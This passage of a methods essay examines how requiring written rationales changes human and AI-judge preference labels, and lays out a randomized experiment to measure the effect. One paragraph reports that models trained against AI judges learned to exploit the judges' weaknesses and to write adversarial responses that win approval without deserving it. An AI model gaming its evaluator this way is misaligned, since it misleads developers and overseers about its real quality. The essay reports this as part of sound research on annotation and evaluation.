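Suppose that in the tenant's case, requiring reasons cuts the share of raters who choose the warmer response from 62% to 20%. The chance that two raters agree then rises from 53% to 68%, whatever the dataset is meant to record. If it is meant to record considered judgment and p* is 30%, the error shrinks from 32 points to 10, but if it is meant to record immediate liking and p* is 62%, the error grows from 0 to 42 points.

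Raters can come to agree because they all read more carefully, or because they all rely on whatever is easiest to cite. Kutlu and colleagues had the second possibility in mind when they chose not to ask for keywords, since workers might then call any page relevant if it contained a word from the query. They also expected workers to converge on similar excerpts, because the quickest way to finish is to copy the first plausible passage. Discarding ratings whose excerpts didn't overlap with anyone else's raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. But a follow-up study in 2018 found that the same filtering lowered accuracy, so shared reasons don't reliably indicate a correct rating.

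"Not relevant" ratings were also harder to support, because a single excerpt can show that a page is relevant but can't show that the whole page is irrelevant. Some workers who gave this rating wrote "N/A" instead of an excerpt. The researchers considered waiving the requirement for these ratings, but worried that workers would then choose "not relevant" to save effort. Preference raters face a similar problem, because they can quote an error in a response, such as a wrong deadline, but not something the response left out, such as reassurance.

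The researchers had expert judgments to catch such problems. In the pilot, the workers agreed with one another and with an author who had rated the pages without seeing those judgments, but both the workers and the author disagreed with the experts. The researchers never found out why, and switched to a different TREC collection for the main study. There, an author who rated 200 pages blind matched the experts 95% of the time. If the researchers had measured only agreement among raters in the pilot, they would have had no reason to suspect a problem with either the crowd or the experts.

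Preference data usually has no such standard. TREC's assessors answer a deliberately impersonal question, whether a page is on topic regardless of what a particular searcher already knows. A preference is personal and may not even be stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If requiring reasons raised that figure, people might be forming firmer preferences, or they might be remembering the reasons they gave the first time.

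The accuracy gain from excerpts is therefore most relevant to pairs with a checkable answer, in datasets meant to record considered judgment. Even for these, most preference projects ask for free-text reasons, and the evidence that those improve accuracy is weaker. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labeling study by Chang and colleagues (2017) in which written justifications alone did not raise accuracy. In a language-labeling study by Drapeau and colleagues (2016), workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after seeing an opposing argument. This generally raised accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further.

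### From the labeling form to the trained model

A change in the labels matters to a developer if it changes the model trained on them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of changing the labeling form through to the trained models. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel, and randomly assigned each to one of five forms for labeling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither.

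One form asked about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen. Two others asked about them on consecutive screens, one starting with hate speech and the other with offensive language. In the remaining two, people answered one question for their whole batch of up to 50 tweets, then went through the batch again for the other. Three people labeled each of 3,000 tweets on each form. They earned a fixed hourly wage, so the longer forms did not reduce their hourly pay. The excerpt task could have reduced it for slower workers on Mechanical Turk.

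People who used the single screen called 51.6% of tweets offensive, compared with 54.4% to 59.0% on the other forms. The share labeled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% on the single screen to 33.5% among people who labeled a whole batch for hate speech first.

The researchers then trained a separate model on the labels from each form. They used BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, and repeated the training with ten random seeds to reduce the effect of chance. They trained each model on 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750 against the labels from each of the five forms in turn. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had an average accuracy of 77.2% across the two classes, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for models trained on labels from the other four forms.

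The models' predictions differed more than one would expect from those scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the four models trained on the other forms agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90 about which tweets were offensive. The single-screen model agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. The contrast was smaller in the labels themselves, where agreement was about 0.70 to 0.74 among the other four forms and 0.63 to 0.66 between them and the single screen. The contrast may be larger in the predictions because training averaged out much of the random disagreement between people but preserved the shift caused by the form. Predictions about hate speech showed no such clear split.

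Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations of the form's effect. The effect is an error if each tweet has a true label, but if the forms are equally valid, changing the form changes what the model learns to predict. The makers of a preference dataset face the same choice when they specify a target preference.

None of the five forms asked for reasons. The same design could easily test the effect of asking for them, with reward models in place of BERT and pairs of responses in place of tweets. The most informative result would be how often the two reward models scored different responses higher in pairs that neither had seen in training.

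### When the rater is a language model

Developers also use language models, called AI judges, to produce preference labels. AI judges are useful for experiments because a researcher can give a model the same pair twice, with and without a request for reasons, and the second run contains no trace of the first. A person would remember the pair.

One run of each is not enough, because a model's verdict can change when nothing else does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped ranged from 0% to 46% across a dozen questions. The same paper compares a prompt that requests only a label with one that tells the model to think step by step. The prompts also differ in tone and in the criteria they list, so comparing their verdicts would not isolate the effect of reasoning.

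Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the earlier experiment under 12 task designs, all with the same definitions and basic instructions. The designs varied whether the model labeled hate speech and offensive language together or separately and in what order, whether it received tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and whether it had to state its confidence in each label. The models labeled every tweet three times under each design.

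The median agreement was a kappa of 0.91 when the researchers repeated a design with the same model, and 0.76 when they changed the design. A developer who only reran the same prompt would overestimate how stable the labels are.

Requesting a confidence score is the closest of these changes to requiring a rationale, since the model must report something about its label. It raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by an average of 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share labeled as hate speech by 1.0. Reiter and colleagues fitted a statistical model that let the effect vary between language models. Their estimates imply a standard deviation of about 5 points for hate speech, so the request can shift one judge's labels substantially even though it hardly changes the average.

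In the experiment, asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised the share that language models called offensive by 2.7 points. A rationale requirement could also push people and models in opposite directions, which is a reason not to substitute AI judges for people in a study of rationales. The experiment did not test prompts that asked for reasoning, and the researchers did not train models on the labels.

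### Verdict first or reasoning first

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the prompt asks for reasons first, the model computes its verdict partly from the reasons it has just written, whereas reasons written after the verdict cannot change it. The order matters less for human raters, because they can think of reasons before writing anything down.

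*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) provides the most direct count of changed verdicts on pairs. It compares the choice implied by the first token of a judge's output with the verdict the judge reached after writing more. On between 0% and 5.5% of pairs, judges began with the letter of one response, then argued for the other and chose it.

That percentage counts reversals in both directions, which could cancel out, so it is not itself a rationale effect on one response's share.

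Forcing a verdict from the first token can also exaggerate a judge's measured bias towards the first response. Three judges from the Qwen3 family did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers read a choice from the first token anyway, it favored whichever response came first in the prompt. This added 42 points to the measured bias in one comparison, but it changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

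The effect of reasoning first on verdicts seems to depend on the task. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested ways of making AI judges more reliable on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response in each pair follows the instructions better. Reasoning first was the best single method for three of the judges, with accuracies of 87.0% (Claude), 76.4% (GPT-4o) and 70.5% (Llama). Like the web pages, these pairs have a defensible right answer.

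*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examined consistency instead. One of its tests checked whether the response a judge scored higher when rating the two separately also won when the judge compared them directly. When the researchers asked for a verdict without an explanation, most judges became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, weaker judges often became much less consistent, but a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. As with human raters, a consistent judge may still be applying the wrong criterion.

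*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict can concentrate its probability on fewer verdicts, which often made judges perform worse. If people are split 60–40 over a pair, a judge that is nearly certain after reasoning has lost information about that split, even if it picks the more popular response.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that an AI judge's scores agreed better with human annotations when the judge gave the score before the explanation. The judge also needed about 10 tokens per judgment instead of 150. It rated single texts, so this result doesn't conflict with the gains that others found on pairs.

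*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) studied moral questions rather than preference data, comparing the answers of five model families with and without extended reasoning. The majority verdict over three runs changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini and on 9% for Qwen. In all five families, the ethical framework the model gave as its basis changed more often than the verdict. Comparing only the stated reasons would therefore overestimate how many verdicts had changed.

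The length of the explanation can matter too. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested how language models choose between risky options. Asking conversational models for a one-sentence explanation generally moved their choices closer to those of an idealized rational agent, while asking for a full mathematical explanation often moved them back. Claude 4.5 Haiku's choices moved further from the rational agent's with either kind of explanation. For AI judges at least, "with reasons" is therefore too vague a description of an experimental condition.

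*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) extended the comparison to training, as Kern and colleagues did with human annotators. The researchers used data from a larger judge to train one judge to give verdicts directly and another to reason first, then used each to train language models. Models trained with the direct judge learned to exploit its weaknesses and earned high scores from it without improving by the larger judge's assessment. Models trained with the reasoning judge did earn high scores from the larger judge. But whether they were trained with a judge that rated single responses or one that compared pairs, they learned to write adversarial responses, which win a judge's approval without deserving it. The larger judge's high scores were therefore another case of agreement without validity. The reasoning judge also had an extra stage of reinforcement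 learning, so reasoning was not the only difference between the direct and reasoning judges.

### The missing experiment on people

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to compare AI responses with or without a required free-text rationale. Some studies come close to this design. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 comparisons of literary excerpts written by humans and by AI, from readers with graduate training in writing and from general readers. The study required written rationales and had no comparison group that labeled without them. It also excluded participants whose rationales appeared to be AI-generated, so the requirement affected whose preferences were counted and may also have affected the preferences themselves.

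*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) tested how rationales influence human judgment. People rated how plausible an answer was, and arguments for or against it swayed their ratings. But GPT-4o wrote the arguments and the participants only read them, which is different from having to make their own.

No one knows how much requiring reasons changes human preferences between AI responses, or in which direction, so teams that build datasets like HelpSteer2 have no published estimate for adjusting their labels.

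## How to run a randomized comparison on preference data

A team can measure how requiring reasons changes its own preference data by giving the same pairs of responses to randomly assigned groups of raters and asking only some groups for reasons. Kern and colleagues compared labeling forms for tweets this way, and most of their procedure would work for preference data. The team should write down its target preference and main outcome before collecting any labels, so that it can't later choose whichever of several reasonable outcomes happened to show a difference.

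### Assigning raters, blocks or pairs

The software could decide at random, for each pair, whether the rater has to give reasons. Each rater would then work under both conditions, so stable differences between raters, such as a general taste for warm responses, would mostly cancel out. The drawback is carry-over, since a rater who has just explained three choices may look for explainable features in the fourth pair even if nobody asks for reasons. If requiring reasons lowers the rate at which raters choose the warmer response by 24 percentage points, and a third of that shift carries over to pairs without the requirement, the measured effect will be only 16 points.

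Alternatively, raters could label a block of ten pairs under one form and then ten different pairs under the other, with the order of the forms randomized. Raters would switch forms less often, but someone who starts with the form that asks for reasons may keep the habit in the second block. Analyzing only the first blocks avoids this problem, but it discards half the labels and leaves only a comparison between different raters.

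The safest choice is to keep each rater in one arm throughout, as Kern and colleagues did. This also resembles a real project, where a rater who has to give reasons usually has to give them for every pair. It takes more raters. It also can't remove habits they bring from earlier projects, so the team should ask about those before assigning anyone.

Raters in every arm should label the same pairs. If the pairs differed, win rates might differ only because one arm got more pairs with a strong warm response. Each rater should see the pairs in a new random order, with the two responses randomly placed left and right. To include contested material, Kern and colleagues sampled tweets according to how earlier annotators had labeled them. Researchers running a preference experiment could similarly include extra pairs in which one response is warmer and the other more factual, then weight the results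 to match the mix of pairs in the full dataset.

### Three arms

In the no-rationale arm, raters only pick a response. In the rationale arm, they use the project's real form, with its usual guidelines, word limits and warnings about review. These two arms are enough to estimate the rationale effect, but not to tell whether it comes from giving reasons or from doing longer, more tiring work.

A third arm can help separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of writing anything at all. Its raters write about something unrelated, such as a room in their home, at the same point in the form and at the same length. Suppose the warmer response wins 62% of the time in the no-rationale arm, 60% in the unrelated-writing arm and 50% in the rationale arm. Writing of any kind then accounts for 2 of the 12 points, and writing reasons accounts for the other 10. If the warmer response had also won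 50% of the time in the unrelated-writing arm, the team would have no evidence that reasons mattered.

Writing reasons sends raters back to the pair, while unrelated writing takes their attention off it, so the 10 points include any effect of rereading. The poster study had the same weakness. A fourth arm could ask raters to summarize both responses without judging them, which would make them reread without giving reasons. A team that only wants to decide whether to keep its requirement doesn't need this arm, because rereading is part of the requirement's effect.

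### Win rates and feature weights

The simplest outcome to measure is the change in how often response A wins, but A has to mean the same thing in every pair, such as "the warmer response". If A is just the response on the left, it will win about half the time in every arm, whatever effect the requirement to give reasons has.

Even a well-defined average can hide large effects. Suppose that requiring reasons lowers the warmer response's share from 62% to 38% in half the pairs and raises it from 38% to 62% in the other half. The average is 50% in both arms, although the favorite has changed in every pair. Reiter and colleagues found such opposite shifts among AI judges. Showing tweets in groups of six instead of one at a time raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

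The team can learn more by estimating how much weight each arm gives to features of the responses. Let w be A's lead over B in warmth and f its lead in factual accuracy, and let T be 1 in the rationale arm and 0 in the no-rationale arm. The model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = (b_w + c_w T) w + (b_f + c_f T) f

where p is the chance that a rater chooses A. The b terms are the weights without a requirement, and the c terms are the changes that the requirement causes. In the first version of the tenant example, the weight on warmth falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the weight on facts rises from 0.5 to 1.0, so c_w is −0.5 and c_f is +0.5.

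These weights can distinguish between explanations that the tenant's pair alone could not. In the second version of the example, raters have always cared about facts but notice more of them when they have to give reasons, so their effective weight on facts rises from 0.5 to 1.5 while their weight on warmth stays at 1.0. A fall in the weight on warmth would therefore be hard to explain by better fact-checking alone. In real data, though, a rater who is busy checking facts may also pay less attention to tone, which could lower the weight on warmth too.

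Someone outside the experiment should score the features without knowing how any arm voted, because raters who have just praised a response's accuracy will probably score it as more accurate. The team should also check the ratio of the weights as well as their size. If the requirement only makes raters less erratic, all the weights grow in proportion, for example from 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.2 and 0.6. The vote shares then move further from 50%, but the favorite in each pair stays the same.

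### Excess disagreement

Another way to catch opposite shifts is to count how often raters in different arms disagree about the same pair. Some of that disagreement would occur anyway. Suppose raters choose A 70% of the time without giving reasons and 60% of the time when they give them. A random label from one arm will differ from a random label from the other 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). Two raters in the no-rationale arm would already disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the excess over that arm is only 4 points.

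Using the no-rationale arm as the only baseline can be misleading, though. If the shares were reversed, with A winning 60% without reasons and 70% with them, disagreement between the arms would still be 46%, but disagreement within the no-rationale arm would be 48%. The excess would be −2 points, even though the rationale effect is as large as before.

The team can fix this by also measuring disagreement within the rationale arm and subtracting the average of the two. That average is 45% in both cases, which leaves an excess of 1 point. In general,

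disagreement between arms − average disagreement within arms = (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares choosing A with and without the requirement. The expected excess is the square of the rationale effect on that pair, so shifts in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. An average excess of 1 point across the dataset corresponds to a typical shift of about 10 points per pair, in one direction or the other. In the example where the average win rate stayed at 50%, the excess would be nearly 6 points.

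To calculate it, the team needs labels from at least two raters per pair in each arm. The team also needs many pairs, because squaring makes a small effect much smaller. A 4-point shift produces an excess of only 0.16 points, which most experiments could not distinguish from zero.

### How many raters?

Small effects are worth planning for. Reiter and colleagues calculated that the share of tweets receiving each label had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across the five human forms. None of those forms asked for reasons, but the result suggests that an ordinary change to a form may shift these shares by a few points rather than 20.

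Suppose a team wants to detect a change in the warmer response's win rate from 60% to 64%. It plans to test at the usual 5% level and wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of this size four times in five. If every label were independent, each arm would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 0.04² ≈ 2,305 labels

Labels from the same rater aren't independent, because someone who likes warm responses tends to choose them. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one rater's labels are. With m labels per rater, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each rater supplies 20 labels and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and each arm needs about 4,500 labels from 225 raters. The table below gives figures for other effects under the same assumptions.

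| Change in win rate | Labels per arm if independent | Labels per arm, 20 per rater | Raters per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 62% | 9,322 | 18,178 | 909 |
| 60% to 64% | 2,305 | 4,495 | 225 |
| 60% to 70% | 353 | 688 | 35 |

Having each rater label more comparisons reduces the number of raters needed but increases the total number of labels. With 50 labels per rater, detecting a 4-point effect would take about 159 raters and nearly 8,000 labels per arm.

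If a plain label takes two minutes and a label with writing takes four, collecting 4,500 labels in each of three arms would take 750 hours. At $15 an hour, that is $11,250 before platform fees. The no-rationale arm accounts for only a fifth of the cost, and a team that planned to collect labels with reasons anyway would spend another two-fifths even without the experiment.

If each rater were tested under both conditions and gave 10 labels in each, two arms would need about 219 raters in total instead of 450, provided there were no carry-over. If a third of the effect carried over, the measured effect would shrink from 4 points to 2.7. Detecting it would then take 2.25 times as many raters, or about 490, and the estimate would still be too small.

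The number of pairs matters too. The 4,500 labels could cover 1,500 pairs three times each or 30 pairs 150 times each. Suppose the rationale effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the team wants to generalize to new pairs. With 1,500 pairs, this variation barely changes the standard error of the average effect, which stays at about 1.4 points. With 30 pairs, it raises the standard error to about 2.3 points, and a 4-point effect would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

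### When raters drop out

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if more raters quit one than another. *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* (Zhou and Fishbach, 2016) reports that between 30% and 50% of participants quit some online experiments. Uneven dropout produced the plausible but false conclusion that explaining one's view on gun rights makes people less favorable to guns. It could easily cause the same kind of error in a study of rationales. *A practical guide to dealing with attrition in political science experiments* reports that political scientists have mostly ignored the problem.

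Joe and Leif (2020), in *Data Replicada #6*, traced how this can happen. They repeated a marketing experiment in which some people wrote about three times when resources were scarce and others wrote about three things they had done last week. Everyone then judged the quality of ten computer monitors from their prices. The scarcity group's judgments followed price less closely, as in the original study. But more people had quit that group, and 23.4% of those who remained had not followed the writing instructions sensibly, compared with 11.1% in the other group. People who had not followed the instructions also rated the monitors less sensibly. Among those who had followed them, there was no sign of the effect.

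Joe and Leif suggest that honest participants quit because they couldn't think of three examples, while careless ones typed anything and stayed. The original researchers replied that the two groups in their data had given similar shares of poor answers. Either way, the dropout gap shows that two writing tasks can differ in difficulty even when they require the same number of items. A team using an unrelated-writing arm should pilot that task, adjusting it until it takes about as long as writing reasons and about as many raters drop out.

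Unequal length between arms is itself a problem. *Developing and testing a web‐based intervention to encourage early help‐seeking* describes a four-arm online health trial in which the group with the fewest pages kept about twice as many participants as any other, and recommends giving every group about the same amount of material. An unrelated-writing arm matches the rationale arm in length, but the no-rationale arm is still shorter.

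The team could also warn everyone about the writing before assigning them to groups, so that people who dislike writing leave early. Joe and Leif tried something similar in a study of 2,101 people. Before assigning anyone a writing topic, they warned a randomly chosen half of the participants and gave them a tedious vowel-counting task. This sharply reduced dropout, but many more people still quit the scarcity group than the other group.

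A baseline block is a better check. Before assignment, every rater labels perhaps five pairs without giving reasons. If the people who finish each arm differed in these early labels, dropout has made the arms unequal. The team can also use these labels to adjust for the differences. Background questions should come before assignment too, as *Dropout analysis* recommends, because different kinds of people can leave each arm even when dropout rates are equal. Kern and colleagues asked about demographics at the end and found no meaningful imbalance, but that check missed anyone who quit before reaching the questions.

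The team should report dropout for each arm and keep the labels of raters who quit partway. It can also calculate how much the missing raters could change the result. Suppose nobody quits the no-rationale arm, but 20% quit the rationale arm before labeling anything, and the rest choose A 64% of the time. With everyone included, the rationale arm would choose A 51% of the time if all the missing raters chose B, and 71% if they all chose A. Neither extreme is likely, but this 20-point range is far wider than the 4-point effect the team is looking for.

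### Pay and fatigue

Paying per label gives raters in the writing arms a lower hourly wage. At 50 cents per label, someone who takes two minutes earns $15 an hour, and someone who takes four earns $7.50. The lower-paid raters have more reason to rush or quit, and the team could mistake the effect of lower pay for an effect of giving reasons.

In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) found that pay made no substantial difference to the performance of 359 Mechanical Turk workers but predicted who dropped out. Unequal pay may therefore matter mainly because it changes who stays. In *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) cite earlier experiments in which higher pay and clearer advance instructions each reduced dropout on the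 same platform.

Paying by the hour removes the difference in wages but rewards slow work, so the team should record how long each label takes. It should recruit everyone through a single advertisement with one hourly rate and assign raters to arms only after they accept. If the team advertised the arms as separate jobs, raters could choose between them, which may have happened in the web-page experiment by Kutlu and colleagues.

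Even with hourly pay, raters who write about every pair will be more tired by the twentieth pair than raters who only click. Kern and colleagues found that models predicted offensive-language labels less well when people had given those labels in their second pass through the tweets, and they suspected fatigue. They found no similar pattern for hate speech, so the explanation is uncertain.

Random ordering keeps fatigue from always affecting the same pairs. The team can then compare the rationale effect on each rater's first five pairs with the effect on the last five. An effect that appears only near the end is probably partly due to fatigue, although raters might also have developed stock reasons by then. The unrelated-writing arm helps distinguish these two explanations, because its raters get tired without practicing reasons.

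### When a chatbot writes the reasons

Raters who are asked to write reasons may use a chatbot to write them. If they paste in both responses and ask for a justification, they may also let the chatbot choose the better response. The label then records the chatbot's preference, and the arm that requires reasons will contain more of these labels.

The best recent evidence suggests that AI assistance is rare on at least one good platform. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those cases. Assistance was more likely on longer tasks, which is a concern for the writing arms. The histories did not cover other chatbots, and most of these workers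 used at least one.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found much larger differences between platforms in a survey with several open-ended questions. In July and August 2025, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. These figures are estimates, based mainly on whether participants copied and pasted text or admitted to using AI.

If chatbots supply even 8% of the labels in the rationale arm, they could shift the result by more than the effect the team planned to detect in the sample-size example. Suppose raters would choose A 60% of the time, but chatbots always choose B. A's share falls by 0.6 points if chatbots supply 1% of the labels and by 4.8 points if they supply 8%. Real chatbots wouldn't always choose B, but the example shows why the team needs to know how many raters use them.

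AI use can affect choices as well as text. Of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 52.6% included help with choices, ratings or exact answers. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else. On a simple comprehension question, 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Chatbots answer that question easily, so many of these people may have answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, without much care. Almost all of them were on Mechanical Turk, so the difference may also reflect the platform.

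The unrelated-writing arm doesn't fully control for this, because someone who wants help describing a room has no reason to show a chatbot the two responses. The team should ask raters in every arm not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin made this request on Prolific, they detected no AI use among 50 people, compared with 8% without the request, but a difference that small could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk appeared to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of participants then gave one-word or irrelevant answers. Recording paste events and keystrokes in every arm, with raters' consent, is less disruptive.

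### Filters that apply to only one arm

Deleting a label because its rationale looks suspicious biases a comparison with an arm that writes no rationales. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written responses, 56.8% excluded them and 38.6% rejected the submissions. Both practices may be sensible when collecting text.

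Suppose 20% of raters in both arms click at random, while the rest choose A 64% of the time. A's share is then 61.2% in each arm. If the team removes the random clickers from the rationale arm because their reasons make no sense, A's share in that arm rises to 64%. The team would find a 2.8-point effect even though requiring reasons changed nobody's choice. Kutlu and colleagues' filter for excerpts that don't overlap would cause the same problem, because raters who aren't asked for excerpts can't fail it.

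Applying the same filter to every arm is better, but it can still leave different kinds of raters in each arm if they take the test after assignment. If requiring reasons makes people more careful, more of them will pass an attention check in the rationale arm. The team should therefore screen raters using the baseline block and keep everyone who passes. It can report a second analysis without suspected AI users, as long as the main analysis includes them.

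### A reward model for each arm

To find out whether the change matters for training, the team can train one reward model on each arm's labels. The starting model, training settings, pairs and number of labels should be the same across arms. The team should repeat the training with several random seeds, as Kern and colleagues did with their tweet classifiers, because two runs on identical data can produce different models.

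Both reward models then score pairs that neither was trained on. The team should choose these test pairs without using either arm's labels, and the pairs don't need labels of their own. The main result is how often the two models give the higher score to different responses. Comparing accuracy would require labels, and labels from one form might favor the model trained on that form. Kern and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested each model against labels from every form, but one might appear in a preference experiment.

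As with raters, models would disagree somewhat even if asking for reasons had no effect. The team can estimate this baseline by randomly dividing the raters in each arm into two halves and training a model on each half. If models from the same arm disagree on 12% of test pairs and models from different arms disagree on 20%, the excess is 8 points. All the models have to be trained on half an arm's labels, because models trained on more data usually disagree less. Changing only the random seed would give too low a baseline, because it leaves out differences between groups of raters.

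The team can also edit responses to change one feature and compare how each model scores the two versions. For example, it might add a sympathetic opening sentence to an answer without changing the facts, then count how often each model scores the edited version higher. If the no-rationale model does so 70% of the time and the rationale model 50%, requiring rationales has made the reward model less likely to favor that kind of warmth. Raw reward scores are harder to compare because one model's scores may be more spread out than the other's.

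An experiment large enough to measure a change in labels may be too small for this test. With 1,500 pairs, it would have about a fifth as many as HelpSteer2's preference data, and splitting the raters in half would leave each model with only 2,250 labels. Kern and colleagues found that models trained on labels from one of their forms needed more data than the others to predict hate speech reasonably well. A gap between reward models might also shrink with more training data, so the team should repeat the comparison with different amounts of data before assuming the gap would be the same with a full-sized dataset.

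### Which arm is closer to the target?

The experiment can show that requiring reasons lowers the warmer response's share from 62% to 50%, but not which figure is closer to the target preference. More raters would only make the 12-point estimate more precise. The other outcomes don't show which is closer either, because excess disagreement would be the same if the team swapped the names of the arms, and two reward models can disagree and both be wrong.

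When the target is considered judgment, the team can include pairs in which one response contains a known error and compare how often each arm picks the one without it. This tests the arms on checkable errors, but not on tone or usefulness. When the target is later satisfaction, the team has to decide between the arms using feedback from users who have had time to use the response.

It makes sense to collect this outside evidence first on the disagreement pairs, where the choice of arm changes the winner. But three labels per arm are too few to identify those pairs reliably. The majorities in the two arms will differ 56% of the time for a pair like the tenant's, where A's true share falls from 62% to 38%, and 44% of the time for a pair where A's true share is 62% in both arms. When the majorities differ, the team should therefore confirm the difference with new raters in both arms before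 classifying the pair as a disagreement pair.

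## Asking for reasons only after the choice is recorded

A randomized comparison measures how much a rationale requirement changes the labels. To prevent the change instead, a team can try choice-first collection, in which raters record a label before they are asked for a rationale. The rater reads the pair and clicks the better response. The software saves the click and disables the buttons before opening a text box for the rationale, so nothing the rater writes can alter that label. If the women in the poster study had picked a poster before analyzing their reasons, the analysis could not have changed which one they took home.

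Asking for reasons only after the choice is recorded costs almost nothing, because raters do the same work in a different order. But the choice has to be final before the text box appears. If the buttons and the text box share a screen, or the rater can go back a page, some raters will draft their reasons first and then choose to match.

Raters can think ahead even when they can't change a recorded choice. A rater who sees the text box on the first pair will expect it on the second. While still deciding, they may consider which choice they could explain in two sentences, and reject the warmer response because they can't explain its appeal. This is an anticipation effect, a change in the choice caused by expecting to give reasons later. Writing a rationale for one pair can also affect the next choice, as it can in an experiment that switches raters between forms.

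### Expecting to justify a view

The closest evidence on how expecting to give reasons affects answers comes from a study of political attitudes. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Two groups were told that their answers were confidential. The other six were told that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of these six groups learned nothing about that person's politics, while others learned that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

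Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating their attitudes, and the other half did so only afterwards. Participants who expected a conversation knew about it before stating any attitude, so those who rated first were in much the same position as a rater under choice-first collection, who knows while choosing that they will be asked for reasons.

The researchers scored attitudes from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more liberal views, and scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric would score 1 for complexity, while someone who wrote about being torn between disgust at a crime and fear of executing an innocent person would score 3.

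| Expected audience | Attitude, wrote thoughts first | Attitude, stated it first | Complexity, wrote thoughts first | Complexity, stated attitude first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who listed their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal gave attitudes 1.12 points more liberal than those expecting a conservative, compared with a gap of only 0.04 points among people who stated their attitudes first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected both groups to conform, because conforming is a quick and almost automatic way to avoid disagreement. They concluded that conformity depended on having an extended chance to think through the other person's position. The gap in the first group shrank but did not disappear when they adjusted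 for the liberal and conservative thoughts people had listed.

This is encouraging for choice-first collection, since expecting to justify a view had little effect by itself. But there are several reasons not to rely on it for preference labels. The published test statistics are consistent with a gap of up to about 0.4 points among people who stated their attitudes first. These people also seem to have given all four attitudes before writing about any issue, whereas a rater on the twentieth pair has already written nineteen rationales. Most adults already have some view on the death penalty, but a rater comparing two answers about a deposit has to form a preference on the spot. That rater could also compose reasons before clicking, which would recreate the conditions under which people did conform.

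### Who will read the reasons

Whether expecting an audience helps depends heavily on who the audience is. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on questions such as when accountability weakens a bias, when it strengthens one, and whether it changes how people think or only what they say they think. The last question matters for interpreting a label, because a rater who still likes A may pick B to please the reviewer. That label looks the same as one from a rater who is persuaded that B is better, but the first rater would not stand by it later.

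Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountability made people take evidence against their own view more seriously. They also cite experiments in which it made people easier to distract with uninformative cues and more susceptible to plausible but wrong arguments.

In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said accountability does improve it when people must answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. His 1989 experiment fits this description, since complexity was highest (2.05) among people who expected an audience with unknown views and wrote before committing themselves.

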